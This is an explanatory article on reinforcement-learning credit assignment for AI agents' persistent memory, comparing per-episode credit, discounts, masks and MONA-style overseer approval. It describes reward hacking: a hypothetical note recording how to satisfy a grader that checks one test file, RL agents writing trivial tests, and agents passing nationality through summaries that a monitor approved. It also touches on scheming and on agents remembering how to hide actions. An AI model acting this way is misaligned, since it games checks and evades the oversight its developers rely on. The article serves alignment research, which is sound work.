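# Training AI agents to write useful memory without rewarding effects on later tasks

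## Memory across tasks and how training assigns credit

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a user's request or a program's output, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task is over. By default, nothing carries over to the next task, so developers give some agents persistent memory, usually a text store that the agent can write to during one task and read during another. For example, an agent that repairs a company's software might note which command runs the tests, and an agent that opens the same code a week later can read the note instead of searching for the command.

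Training an agent to write good notes raises a problem that training it to fix a bug does not, because a note helps in a later task. If training rewards that help, the agent learns to act for the sake of results beyond its current task. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, would rather not train that habit. The alternative is to train note-writing without rewarding the notes' effects on later tasks.

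### Writing and reading a note store

Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a simple note store for developers who use its Claude models. The notes are files in a directory. The model issues commands to view, create, edit, rename or delete them, and the developer's own application carries out these commands on storage that the developer controls. An automatic instruction tells the model to look at the directory before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works, since its context (the text it can currently see) might be reset at any moment. For software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a checklist of features, and that each later session start by reading them and end by updating the log.

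A related product mounts the store as a folder in the agent's workspace. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* lists user preferences, project conventions and prior mistakes as typical contents. Developers can make a store read-only for a session. Each change to a note also saves a version that can't be altered, so a person can later check which session wrote what.

*Rosetta Memory* (2026) puts the cycle into compact notation. At step $t$ the agent has a memory bank $M_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$. It first reads, pulling from $M_t$ a piece of text $\tilde{m}_t$ that suits the observation. Then it acts, drawing an action from its policy $\pi$, the model's rule for turning what it sees into probabilities over actions:

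$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid [o_t; \tilde{m}_t])$$

Finally, the agent writes to memory, appending an entry about what it saw and did, which produces $M_{t+1}$. In *Rosetta Memory*, this cycle runs through one trajectory with one reward at the end. The only change needed for memory across tasks is that task B begins with the memory bank task A left behind. A memory write is then any action by which the agent stores, changes or deletes something a later task can read, and a memory read is the use of what an earlier task stored.

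In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of agents that work on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that "long-term" memory sometimes means memory that outlasts one attempt at a task and sometimes memory that outlasts one session with a user. A session can contain several attempts, and one attempt can span several sessions. For training, the boundary that matters is the point where rewards stop being added up.

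### How a reward reaches an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Memory systems were late to adopt this method. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) traces a progression from systems that relied on prompts and hand-written rules, through systems that trained some memory operations, to designs that learn the entire system.

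The algorithms that made reinforcement learning popular for language models belong to the policy-gradient family. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces them to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action the model took. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that situation. $\Psi_t$ measures how well things turned out. A positive value makes the action more likely, a negative value makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. Credit, the share of a reward that training attributes to a particular action, enters through $\Psi_t$. The dispute over notes is about which rewards should go into $\Psi_t$ when $a_t$ is a memory write.

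One standard choice for $\Psi_t$ is the return, the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 percent. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. According to the textbook, however, developers who train language models on human preferences normally set $\gamma = 1$ because they treat the model's whole answer as the thing to improve. Every reward within the episode, the stretch of activity over which rewards are summed, then counts in full however late it comes, and rewards outside the episode don't count at all. One task is one episode unless the developer sets a different boundary.

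Raw returns are a noisy training signal. If every attempt at an easy task scores around 0.8, training makes every action in those attempts more likely, whether good or bad. Training therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the return expected from that situation. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the action did than expected. A baseline that depends only on the situation reduces the noise without changing the average update.

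Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from a comparison. The model answers the same question several times, a grader scores each answer, and answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right answers get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. Every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the advantage of the whole answer. GRPO saves a good deal of memory on the training hardware because it doesn't need the second large model that older methods train to predict returns. But it learns only from differences within the group, so if all four answers earn the same reward, all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

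### Why a note is hard to credit

Writing a note takes effort, and the note helps only if the agent reads it in a later task. If the training episode ends with the current task, the total reward reflects the effort but not the benefit. MEMCON, the system presented in *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), is a published example. It learns how to maintain an agent's memory, but its update rule credits each maintenance action only with the current task's reward. *Memory as a Controlled Process* acknowledges that information about the state of the memory can improve later decisions, but that the action receives no credit for benefits in later tasks. The paper describes this as a gap, though a developer who worries about long-range incentives might leave it in place on purpose.

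Later-task payoff is reward earned in a later task because of something written in an earlier one. Cross-task credit is the credit a memory write receives when training passes that payoff back to it. Many researchers see this payoff as the only way to judge a note. *Memory-R2* (2026), which proposes a method for distributing credit across sessions, assumes that only downstream performance shows whether a memory decision was good.

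The raw payoff is still a poor training signal. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), which trains a model to write long-term memory for conversations and coding work, gives four reasons. An early write may matter only when a much later question asks about it, so there is never direct evidence of whether most writes were useful. Giving the final score to every write rewards irrelevant notes written alongside a good one and penalizes good notes written alongside a bad one. When the score is only right or wrong and the GRPO group is small, all the attempts often earn the same score and the update vanishes. Training the part of the system that answers questions can also raise the final score while the notes stay as incomplete as before. *Memory-R2* adds that GRPO compares attempts that began from the same starting point, but attempts that wrote different notes begin the next session with different memory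 states.

Credit is harder to assign in longer runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit in language-model training, cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. When one score covers the whole run, a wrong move at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct moves after it. According to Zhang, a clean measurement of an action's effect would require restoring the exact situation before the action, continuing the run once with that action and once with a substitute, and comparing the rewards.

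Logs of past runs can't replace that experiment, as Zhang shows with a small proof. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides which of two actions the agent takes, and the logged reward is always 1. The log is then equally consistent with a world where choosing the first action over the second raises the expected reward by 0.5 and a world where it lowers it by 0.5. This problem seems especially likely with notes, since an agent may write more of them in projects that were already going well.

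Models can still learn to write memory from task reward despite these obstacles. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) let models keep notes in ordinary files and trained them on task success. The 4-billion-parameter version had a higher average success rate over four test environments than memory systems that needed no training, and it also beat trained methods for compressing the context. But the memory lasted for only one episode, so any effect a note had on success was counted in that episode's reward. The alignment concern begins with memory that persists across episodes, which the paper leaves to future work.

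### Where the incentive stops

*Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes a useful distinction for this worry between two senses of "episode". The report examines whether AI models might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. The intuitive episode is the unit that seems natural to the developer, such as a game of chess, a conversation or a coding task. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize. An update cannot respond to events that happen after it, so if training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode is at most six months long and may be far shorter. Carlsmith counts only consequences that have already happened when the update is made, so a supervisor who rewards an action because she predicts good results next year does not extend the incentivized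 episode to next year.

The period a developer calls an episode can differ from the period over which training actually incentivizes the agent. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can take +1 reward for itself each day or give +10 to the next day's agent, and the developer calls each day an episode. Writing a note is a similar choice, because it takes a small sacrifice today and gives tomorrow's agent a better start. Krueger and colleagues ran this test with simple agents in 2020. Plain policy-gradient training learned to take the +1, so for that algorithm the day was the incentivized episode. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action has earned, sometimes learned to give, in some runs about 90 percent of the time, even though the designers had set it to ignore the next day's reward. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that an agent that usually gives has usually also received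 a gift from the day before, and some of that reward is counted in its estimate for giving. He concludes that a developer has to inspect the training process, and preferably test it, before trusting that the incentives stop at the end of a task.

*Scheming AIs* argues that training punishes a goal that extends beyond the episode whenever that goal leads the model to give up reward within it. Cross-task credit removes this penalty for notes. An agent that gives up a little reward in task A to gain more in task B comes out ahead, so the incentivized episode now runs to the end of B. If hundreds of tasks share the same memory store and training passes credit back through all of them, the episode could become that long. Whether agents acquire such goals even without the incentive is a separate question. One commenter on Carlsmith's post called the concept of the incentivized episode confused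 and thought it could not support conclusions "by definition" about longer-range goals, but allowed that the practical difference might be slight, the difference between impossible and rare.

Persistent memory adds to the worry. The forum post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* observes that the mechanism that lets an agent remember where to file a report would also let it remember skills for hiding its actions. A contributor to another forum discussion, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), expects AI systems that learn on the job to become less myopic, meaning less confined to near-term reward, because the chance to gain influence through that learning will be hard to miss. Both arguments are speculative, and neither rests on an experiment with agents trained to write notes. They help explain the appeal of myopic optimization,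 which trains each action only on its immediate or near-term reward.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, an agent does task A and then task B in the same code repository, and a grader scores each task. Before finishing A, the agent can leave a note. Writing any note lowers A's reward by 0.02 because it takes effort away from A. A useful note might record how to run the tests and which module tends to break, which helps the agent do better work in B. A grader note might record that the grader looks at only one test file, which lets the agent satisfy that file in B and neglect the rest.

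| What the agent writes during A | Change in A's reward | Measured reward in B | Work in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 0 | 0.50 | Ordinary |
| Useful note | −0.02 | 0.80 | Better |
| Note on how to satisfy the grader | −0.02 | 0.95 | No better than with no note |

The grader note is a case of reward hacking, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. The note brings no reward until the agent acts on it in B. A's reward is the same for both notes, and B's reward is higher for the grader note than for the useful one. Can an agent learn to write the useful note if writing it gets no credit for B's reward? And how much capability does a developer lose by withholding that credit?

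## Choosing which rewards reach a memory write

A developer withholds credit for later tasks by changing only $\Psi$ in the update for a memory write. The gradient term that $\Psi$ multiplies stays the same under every credit rule.

### The formula and its restricted forms

Suppose an agent works through a chain of tasks that share one text memory. During task $k$ it writes a note $w_k$, having seen everything in $h_k$, and a grader gives task $k$ the reward $R_k$. The update for the note is

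$$\Delta\theta \propto (C_k - b_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_k \mid h_k)$$

where $b_k$ is a baseline and $C_k$ is the credit:

$$C_k = R_k + g\,R_{k+1} + g^2 R_{k+2} + \dots$$

The between-task discount $g$, a number from 0 to 1, works like $\gamma$ but applies once per task boundary instead of once per step. Any reward the note produces in a later task appears only in the terms that contain $g$.

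*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) uses a formula like this to teach agents to explore. Its method, LaMer, gives an agent up to three attempts at the same game or web-shopping task. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection that it can read during the next one. An action's return is the reward still to come in its own attempt plus the discounted rewards of all later attempts, with a default discount factor of 0.6. LaMer's attempts repeat one task from the same starting point, whereas tasks A and B in the running example are different jobs, but the same calculation applies.

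*MAGE* (2026) also uses separate discounts within and between attempts, but it rewards each attempt for its improvement over the one before. A higher score now therefore leaves less room for improvement later, so each attempt's own score has a weight of only $1 - g$, except in the last attempt. At a discount of 0.6, giving up a point in the current attempt lowers the agent's return by 0.4 of a point. An agent would lose less by sacrificing present reward for a note under this formula than under LaMer's.

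A developer who wants less cross-task credit can restrict the formula in three ways. Setting $g = 0$ gives per-episode credit, where $C_k = R_k$. A fixed horizon of $M$ tasks keeps a window of rewards and drops the rest:

$$C_k = R_k + R_{k+1} + \dots + R_{k+M-1}$$

With $M = 1$, this is the same as per-episode credit, and with $M = 2$, a note also gets credit from one later task. The window has to start at the task where each note is written. If the developer instead splits the chain into fixed blocks of $M$ tasks, notes from the first task in a block get credit from $M - 1$ later tasks, while notes from the last task get credit from none. LaMer is an example of a short horizon because it trains each reflection on the reward of the next attempt.

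A mask goes further than per-episode credit and multiplies the whole update for the write tokens by zero. Training therefore neither reinforces nor discourages those tokens, whereas per-episode credit still discourages a note for taking effort away from the current task.

A mask also requires the developer to label the write tokens. *FoldAct* (2025) does this for agents that summarize their own history. It labels the summary tokens and computes their gradient separately to strengthen their training signal, because summaries that make up 10 percent of the tokens would otherwise get about 10 percent of the signal. A developer could use the same labels to remove that signal instead. Labelling is easy when the agent calls a dedicated memory tool, but harder for the reasoning that led up to the call or for a comment in a source file that a later agent will read. Per-episode credit doesn't need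 these labels if it applies to every token in the task.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal counterpart to per-episode credit. Its myopic optimization counts only the reward of the next action, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 or a horizon of one step. The paper proves that a myopic agent has an incentive to control its current state and rewards but not later ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. Applied to tasks instead of steps, the theorem implies that an agent in task A has no incentive to shape the memory that task B starts from. The developer wanted this property, but it also removes the agent's reason to write a useful note. MONA limits credit to each step, whereas limiting it to each task still lets the agent learn plans, including bad ones, that run over many steps of one task.

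These restrictions change the quantity being estimated rather than reduce the noise in an estimate of a note's value. Zhang's proposed comparison of an action with a substitute depends on a stated horizon, and changing the horizon changes the credit's true value. Per-episode credit measures the note's effect on the current task, so more data won't make it an estimate of the note's value across tasks.

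### The running example under each rule

In the running example, writing either note lowers A's reward by 0.02. The useful note raises B's reward by 0.30 and the grader note raises it by 0.45. Compared with writing nothing, the useful note therefore gets a net credit of $-0.02 + 0.30g$ and the grader note gets $-0.02 + 0.45g$.

| Credit rule | Useful note | Grader note |
|---|---|---|
| $g = 1$, or a horizon of two tasks | +0.28 | +0.43 |
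| $g = 0.6$ | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| $g = 0.05$ | −0.005 | +0.0025 |
| $g = 0$ (per-episode credit) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Mask on write tokens | No update | No update |

Training encourages the useful note when the discount $g$ is above about 0.067 and discourages it below that. For the grader note, the threshold is about 0.044. A developer who lowers $g$ gradually therefore passes through a range where training encourages only the grader note, which is the bad one. The grader note leads by $0.15g$ at every discount, so lowering $g$ never puts the useful note ahead.

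The result depends on both notes reducing immediate reward by the same amount. Suppose the grader note reduced it by 0.05 because the agent first had to probe the grader to learn how it worked. The useful note would then earn more than the grader note at any discount factor below 0.2, and its credit would be positive between 0.067 and 0.2. Discounting can filter out hacks that require a large immediate sacrifice of reward, but not a hack that gives up as little as the honest behaviour, and writing a line of text gives up very little.

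At $g = 0$, writing either note lowers the agent's reward, so training discourages writing notes. The figure of 0.02 is invented, but developers do penalize agents for effort. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model with a penalty that grows with the agent's thinking tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty rises steeply for short runs and flattens out for long ones, so one extra tool call to save a note would add more to the penalty on a short, easy task than on a long, hard one.

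How strongly training discourages notes depends on the algorithm. Suppose four attempts at A all succeed, two with a note and a reward of 0.78 and two without a note and a reward of 0.80. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.01, so the attempts with notes get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. These are the same advantages it would give if two attempts were wrong and two were right. Cursor dropped the division because it greatly inflates small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct. Without it, the advantages are −0.01 and +0.01, so training discourages notes a hundred times less strongly.

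Note-writing can also survive at $g = 0$ because the updates don't discourage it. If all four attempts include a note that lowers reward by the same amount, the baseline cancels the reduction and the update is zero. An agent also loses no reward in a task if it writes its note after the grader has scored that task, as LaMer's agents do with their reflections. Per-episode credit then neither removes the note nor improves it.

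There is some evidence that behaviour with delayed benefits can persist after delayed credit is removed. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents trained with a discount of 0 between episodes kept exploring in simple problems, such as choosing among three slot machines with unknown payouts, with no appreciable drop in performance. Their choices began close to random and settled down as they gathered experience. This is weak evidence about notes, because an agent that knows nothing yet loses nothing by choosing at random, whereas a note that takes effort away from the task hurts performance on it. Still, a developer can't assume that $g = 0$ will stop agents from writing notes in practice. A developer who wants good notes at $g = 0$ has to add another signal, such as an overseer's approval of the note when it is written.

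### Stop-gradient in vector memory and in text memory

Researchers often use stop-gradient to keep a later task from training an earlier one. This operation leaves a value unchanged in the forward computation but blocks gradients from passing back through it. Whether it keeps a later task's rewards from reinforcing earlier memory writes depends on what the memory consists of.

Some systems carry memory forward as numbers. The memory might be a hidden state, a set of learned vectors, or cached keys and values, which are intermediate results that a language model keeps for each token it has read. In a post about summarization in its coding agent, Cursor mentions early research on memory of this kind and adds that it is currently much slower than text. With vector memory, the later task's loss $L_{k+1}$ depends smoothly on the stored vector $z_k$, which depends smoothly on the parameters that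 produced it. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{dL_{k+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L_{k+1}}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L_{k+1}}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{dz_k}{d\theta}$$

The term $\partial L_{k+1}/\partial\theta$ trains the agent to use the memory it has. The product after it carries the gradient back across the task boundary and trains the agent to write memory. Applying stop-gradient to $z_k$ removes this product.

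A toy case with invented numbers shows the effect. A writer with one parameter, $w = 2$, stores the value $z = 2$. A reader with one parameter, $r = 3$, multiplies the stored value by $r$ and outputs 6, where the right answer is 5. The squared error is 1, and its derivative is 4 with respect to $r$ and 6 with respect to $w$. Stop-gradient on $z$ leaves the error and the derivative for $r$ unchanged but sets the derivative for $w$ to 0, so only the reader learns.

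The same mechanism can apply a partial discount. In the pseudocode below, the mixture on the marked line equals `z_new`, but the backward signal is multiplied by $g$ each time it crosses a task boundary.

```
z = initial_vectors
for k in 1..K:
    out   = agent(task[k], z)
    loss += task_loss(out, R[k])       # reward from task k only
    z_new = write_vectors(out)
    z     = g * z_new + (1 - g) * stop_gradient(z_new)    # g = 0 cuts fully
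backward(loss)
```

The comment about `R[k]` matters because the agent's ordinary sampled actions in task $k$ also affect what the vectors contain. If the developer includes rewards from later tasks in the return for those actions, those rewards still train the agent's behaviour in task $k$, even with a stop-gradient on every vector.

With text memory, no gradient passes through the note in the first place. The model samples words, and a word can't change by a tiny amount in response to a tiny change in the parameters. Stop-gradient applied to the stored text therefore does nothing. Credit crosses the boundary only through the number $C_k$ that multiplies the log-probability of the write tokens, so the cut has to happen where the training code adds up rewards:

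```
memory = ""
for k in 1..K:
    run[k] = agent(task[k], memory)    # records tokens and log-probabilities
    R[k]   = grade(run[k])
    memory = run[k].memory_at_end      # plain text

for k in 1..K:
    later = sum(g**j * R[k+j] for j in 1..M-1 if k+j <= K)
    for token in run[k]:
        if token.is_write and MASK_WRITES: continue
        credit = R[k] + (later if token.is_write else 0)
        loss  -= (credit - baseline) * token.logprob
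```

Setting `g = 0` or `M = 1` gives per-episode credit, and `MASK_WRITES` drops the write tokens from the update.

A text-memory method can contain a stop-gradient and still credit the writer for everything that follows. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, train agents to summarize their history when it no longer fits in the context. They want the agent to behave after the summary as it would have behaved with the full history. To measure this, they run the same model on both versions and add up how far its predictions for each next token diverge, which gives a distortion $D$ for the summary $m$. The gradient of their objective has two parts:

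$$\mathbb{E}\left[-D(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[-\nabla_\theta D(m)\right]$$

The part with $\log \pi_\theta(m)$ trains the summary, and $D$ enters it as a plain number, as $C_k$ does above. The other part trains the actions after the summary. *RECAP* applies the stop-gradient to the full-history predictions, which serve as a fixed target. The summary's reward still consists of the summary's consequences, so the stop-gradient does not separate the two.

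More careful credit assignment doesn't stop later rewards from reaching a memory write either. *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) samples several candidate memories from the same history, runs several continuations from each, and credits each candidate with the average final reward of its continuations. This average is much less noisy than one final score, so in the running example the agent would learn more reliably that the grader note earns the most reward.

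### Later rewards still train reading

Withholding cross-task credit does not require a developer to throw away B's reward. It can train everything the agent does in B, including how it uses what it finds in memory:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{t \in B} (R_B - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid [o_t; \tilde{m}_t])$$

The recalled text $\tilde{m}_t$ appears in the formula only as input to the agent. The formula has no term for the probability of having written that text, so the reward reinforces using the text well but not writing it. An agent that finds the grader note in B will still learn to exploit it, because doing so earns reward within B.

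The same parameters $\theta$ produce both reading and writing, so an update that improves one can alter the other. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents that summarize their own history when the context fills up, though it studied them only within single tasks. One version credited the summaries with the task's final reward, and the other masked the summary tokens. The credited summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, while the masked ones got shorter. Masking write tokens therefore doesn't freeze writing. The masked summaries might have shortened because of other training pressures on the model, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

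One way to weaken the link between later rewards and memory writes is to use separate models to write and read memory. A developer could then train the reader on later rewards without changing the writer's parameters. Mao and colleagues use a 3-billion-parameter model to build the memory and a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from it, but they train both on the final reward, so they don't test this.

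### Summaries inside one task

The summaries in *RECAP* and *CompactionRL* are examples of context compaction, a boundary case for any rule about credit. When the agent's history nears its context limit, the agent writes a summary, drops most of the history and continues from the summary and its last few steps. Like a memory note, the summary helps the agent later, when it can no longer see what the summary describes. But the summary isn't used in later tasks, and the reward it helps to earn belongs to the same episode, so per-episode credit rewards summaries in full.

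The quality of the summaries matters a good deal. Li and colleagues kept one model as the acting agent and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 percent. Crediting summaries with the task reward also helped more than masking them, though not by the same amount everywhere:

| Model and benchmark | Summaries masked | Summaries credited |
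|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.4 | 20.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the difference for GLM-4.5-Air is 1.9 points, and the standard deviation over three evaluations is 2.4 points with masked summaries and 0.7 with credited ones. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference is 1.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.4, so it is less likely to be due to chance. The gap of nearly 8 points for the smaller model on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, is much less likely to be due to chance.

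The method behind these results also shows what a developer must switch off at a task boundary. Li and colleagues train a critic, a second model that predicts the reward still to come, and calculate each token's advantage from how events compare with that prediction. They split each run into segments at the summaries. Placing the final reward at the end of every segment would make it look closer to early actions than it was, so they shrink the advantages in each segment according to how many tokens follow that segment. Without this correction, GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4 to 63.0.

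Between separate tasks, by contrast, a developer would want no reward carried back. The critic needs the same restriction. A critic that learned from the combined rewards of task A and a later task B would raise its prediction as soon as the agent saved a promising note in A. The note would then get credit for B's expected reward, even though the training code never added B's reward to A's return. To prevent this, the critic must learn from the current task's reward alone and predict zero once that task ends.

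Whether text counts as a summary or a note depends on where the developer ends the task. If the developer merges ten related software tickets into one long task, the notes passed between tickets become summaries, and per-episode credit rewards them in full. The agent then learns to act for rewards up to nine tickets away, even though the formula is the same. Developers can tell the two apart by checking whether the text survives after the grader issues the reward. If an agent saves its summary in a folder it can open during the next task, the summary is also a memory write, and the developer should credit it only with the reward of the task that produced it.

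### What developers disclose

When Cursor trains Composer 2, one attempt can consist of several stretches of work joined by summaries that the model writes itself, a process called compaction. Cursor applies the final reward to every token in the chain, which makes summaries that led to good results more likely and those that lost critical information less likely. Cursor found that this consistently reduced errors compared with a separate summarization prompt, while using far fewer tokens. Li and colleagues state that their method is part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Both methods assign credit within a single task.

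OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction, and reports that it could work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) credits GPT-5.2-Codex with further improvements in long work through compaction. These descriptions are broad enough to be compatible with Cursor's rule and with several others. They show that a single task can now be very long, so the choice of where a task ends matters more.

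Newer products are moving from summaries toward notes. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it explained that repeated compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes across context windows instead. Those notes would count as memory writes if they remained available to the next task. Anthropic presented its memory tool in 2025 as a way to carry learning across sessions. On its Transparency Hub, a site that summarizes its models, Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large datasets, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant that acts on the values in Claude's constitution. That description is too general for an outsider to tell whether a model that writes notes for later sessions was ever rewarded for the notes' effects on those sessions.

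## Rewarding notes by an overseer's approval when they are written

A developer who doesn't reward notes for their effects on later tasks can have an overseer rate each note when it is written. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose whichever action an overseer would rate most highly on reflection. Such an agent doesn't need to pursue distant results, because the overseer considers them when rating its actions.

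Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the method whose myopic half supplies per-episode credit, turns this proposal into a training objective. Rohin Shah, its senior author, traced the idea back to Christiano in the comments on the blog post where Farquhar and colleagues introduced the method. He described the team's contribution as stating the idea rigorously, separating it from similar ideas and testing it.

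### The objective

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent in state $s_i$ learns to pick the action that maximizes its immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn afterwards:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right] \right)$$

MONA removes the sum over later steps and puts one number in its place:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

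Here $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward, which the agent gets immediately for the action. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the work.

In their post, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways that training can make an agent take account of the future. In "foresight-via-optimization", the agent tries things, and training reinforces earlier actions that led to high reward later, even if nobody understands why they worked. In "foresight-via-reward", a person predicts that an action will help and rewards it now. MONA relies entirely on the second, so the agent learns only long-range plans that made sense to the overseer in advance.

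MONA differs from much of what researchers call process supervision, in which a grader scores each step of the work. Developers usually still train the agent on the sum of those scores, so a step that sets up a later hack gets credit for the hack's reward. In the main MONA experiments, the team gave both sets of agents the same scores and changed only whether earlier steps got credit for later rewards.

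For a note $w_k$ written during task $k$, the corresponding credit is

$$C_k = R_k + r^A_k$$

where $r^A_k$ is the approval the note receives. This treats a whole task as one step, a longer step than any in the MONA experiments with language models, which used two steps per episode. In a podcast interview by Filan (2025), David Lindner, another of MONA's authors, suggested choosing the longest step in which the model could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan from which the developer couldn't recover. A coding task of a few dozen turns may well satisfy that test, but a week of unattended work on a company's servers may not.

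### What the agent still has reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues prove their theorem about a myopic agent's incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from the agent's decision to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something in the graph if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective. For an ordinary agent, paths run from the current action through the later states to the later rewards. For a MONA agent, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count, and the paths to them pass only through the current state.

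Because the overseer's approval is still rewarded, the agent in the running example has an incentive to write a note the overseer will approve of, whether the note is better or only looks better. The proof also covers only what training rewards, and an agent might pursue later payoffs for some other reason. Richard Ngo raised that objection to myopic training in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that they can't rule it out.

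A developer can also mix the two kinds of foresight. The paper's $M$-step version counts real rewards for a limited window and puts the approval at the end of it:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1})\right]$$

As written, the window covers the current step and the next $M$ steps, although in the team's gridworld experiments a horizon of 1 means fully myopic. If each step is a task and the window reaches B, the note gets full credit for B's reward and the approval covers only what comes after B. The grader note earns its extra 0.45 in B, so this version would bring back the hack.

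Lengthening the window doesn't always improve long-run results, either. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, which Lindner reconstructed from memory for Filan, one path gives rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and the other gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward picks the first path and ends with 91. An agent that counts the first two compares −9 with +9, picks the second path and ends with −91. A developer therefore can't assume that crediting notes for one later task gives results between those of crediting them for none and for a hundred.

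### Three experiments from early 2025

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and on toy agents in a grid. None of the agents kept memory between tasks, so the results apply to notes only by analogy.

In the first environment, test-driven development, the model reads a description of a small programming problem and writes ten tests for it. It then writes the code and earns reward when the code passes those tests. A second language model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The agent can therefore make its second step easier by writing tests that are easy to pass, much as the grader note in A makes B easy. After about 500 training steps, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same trivial test ten times, then wrote code that passed it without solving the problem. The MONA agents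 earned less measured reward, but their code did better on held-out tests. These results held across ten random seeds. Because earlier training had already made the model good at such problems, the team prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

Filan asked why the MONA agents didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answered that MONA's training gave them no incentive to, and that the scoring model, though told to check correctness, probably also scored more thorough tests higher. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. This matters for notes because per-episode credit gives the useful note and the grader note the same −0.02. If the approver also scores them equally, training favors neither, and the outcome depends on which one the model already tends to write.

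The second environment, loan applications, most resembles memory. The model first summarizes an application, then accepts or rejects it with only its own summary to go on, just as an agent on a later task has only the note. The team generated the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality always predicted it. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor, another language model, penalized any reference to nationality in the summary.

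Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than an agent can without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed close to zero. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, so the correct decisions stayed the same. These agents' scores dropped sharply, so nationality was reaching the decision through summaries that the monitor had passed. The MONA agents scored about as high as an agent can without using nationality, and the change made little difference to them. Each result covers five seeds.

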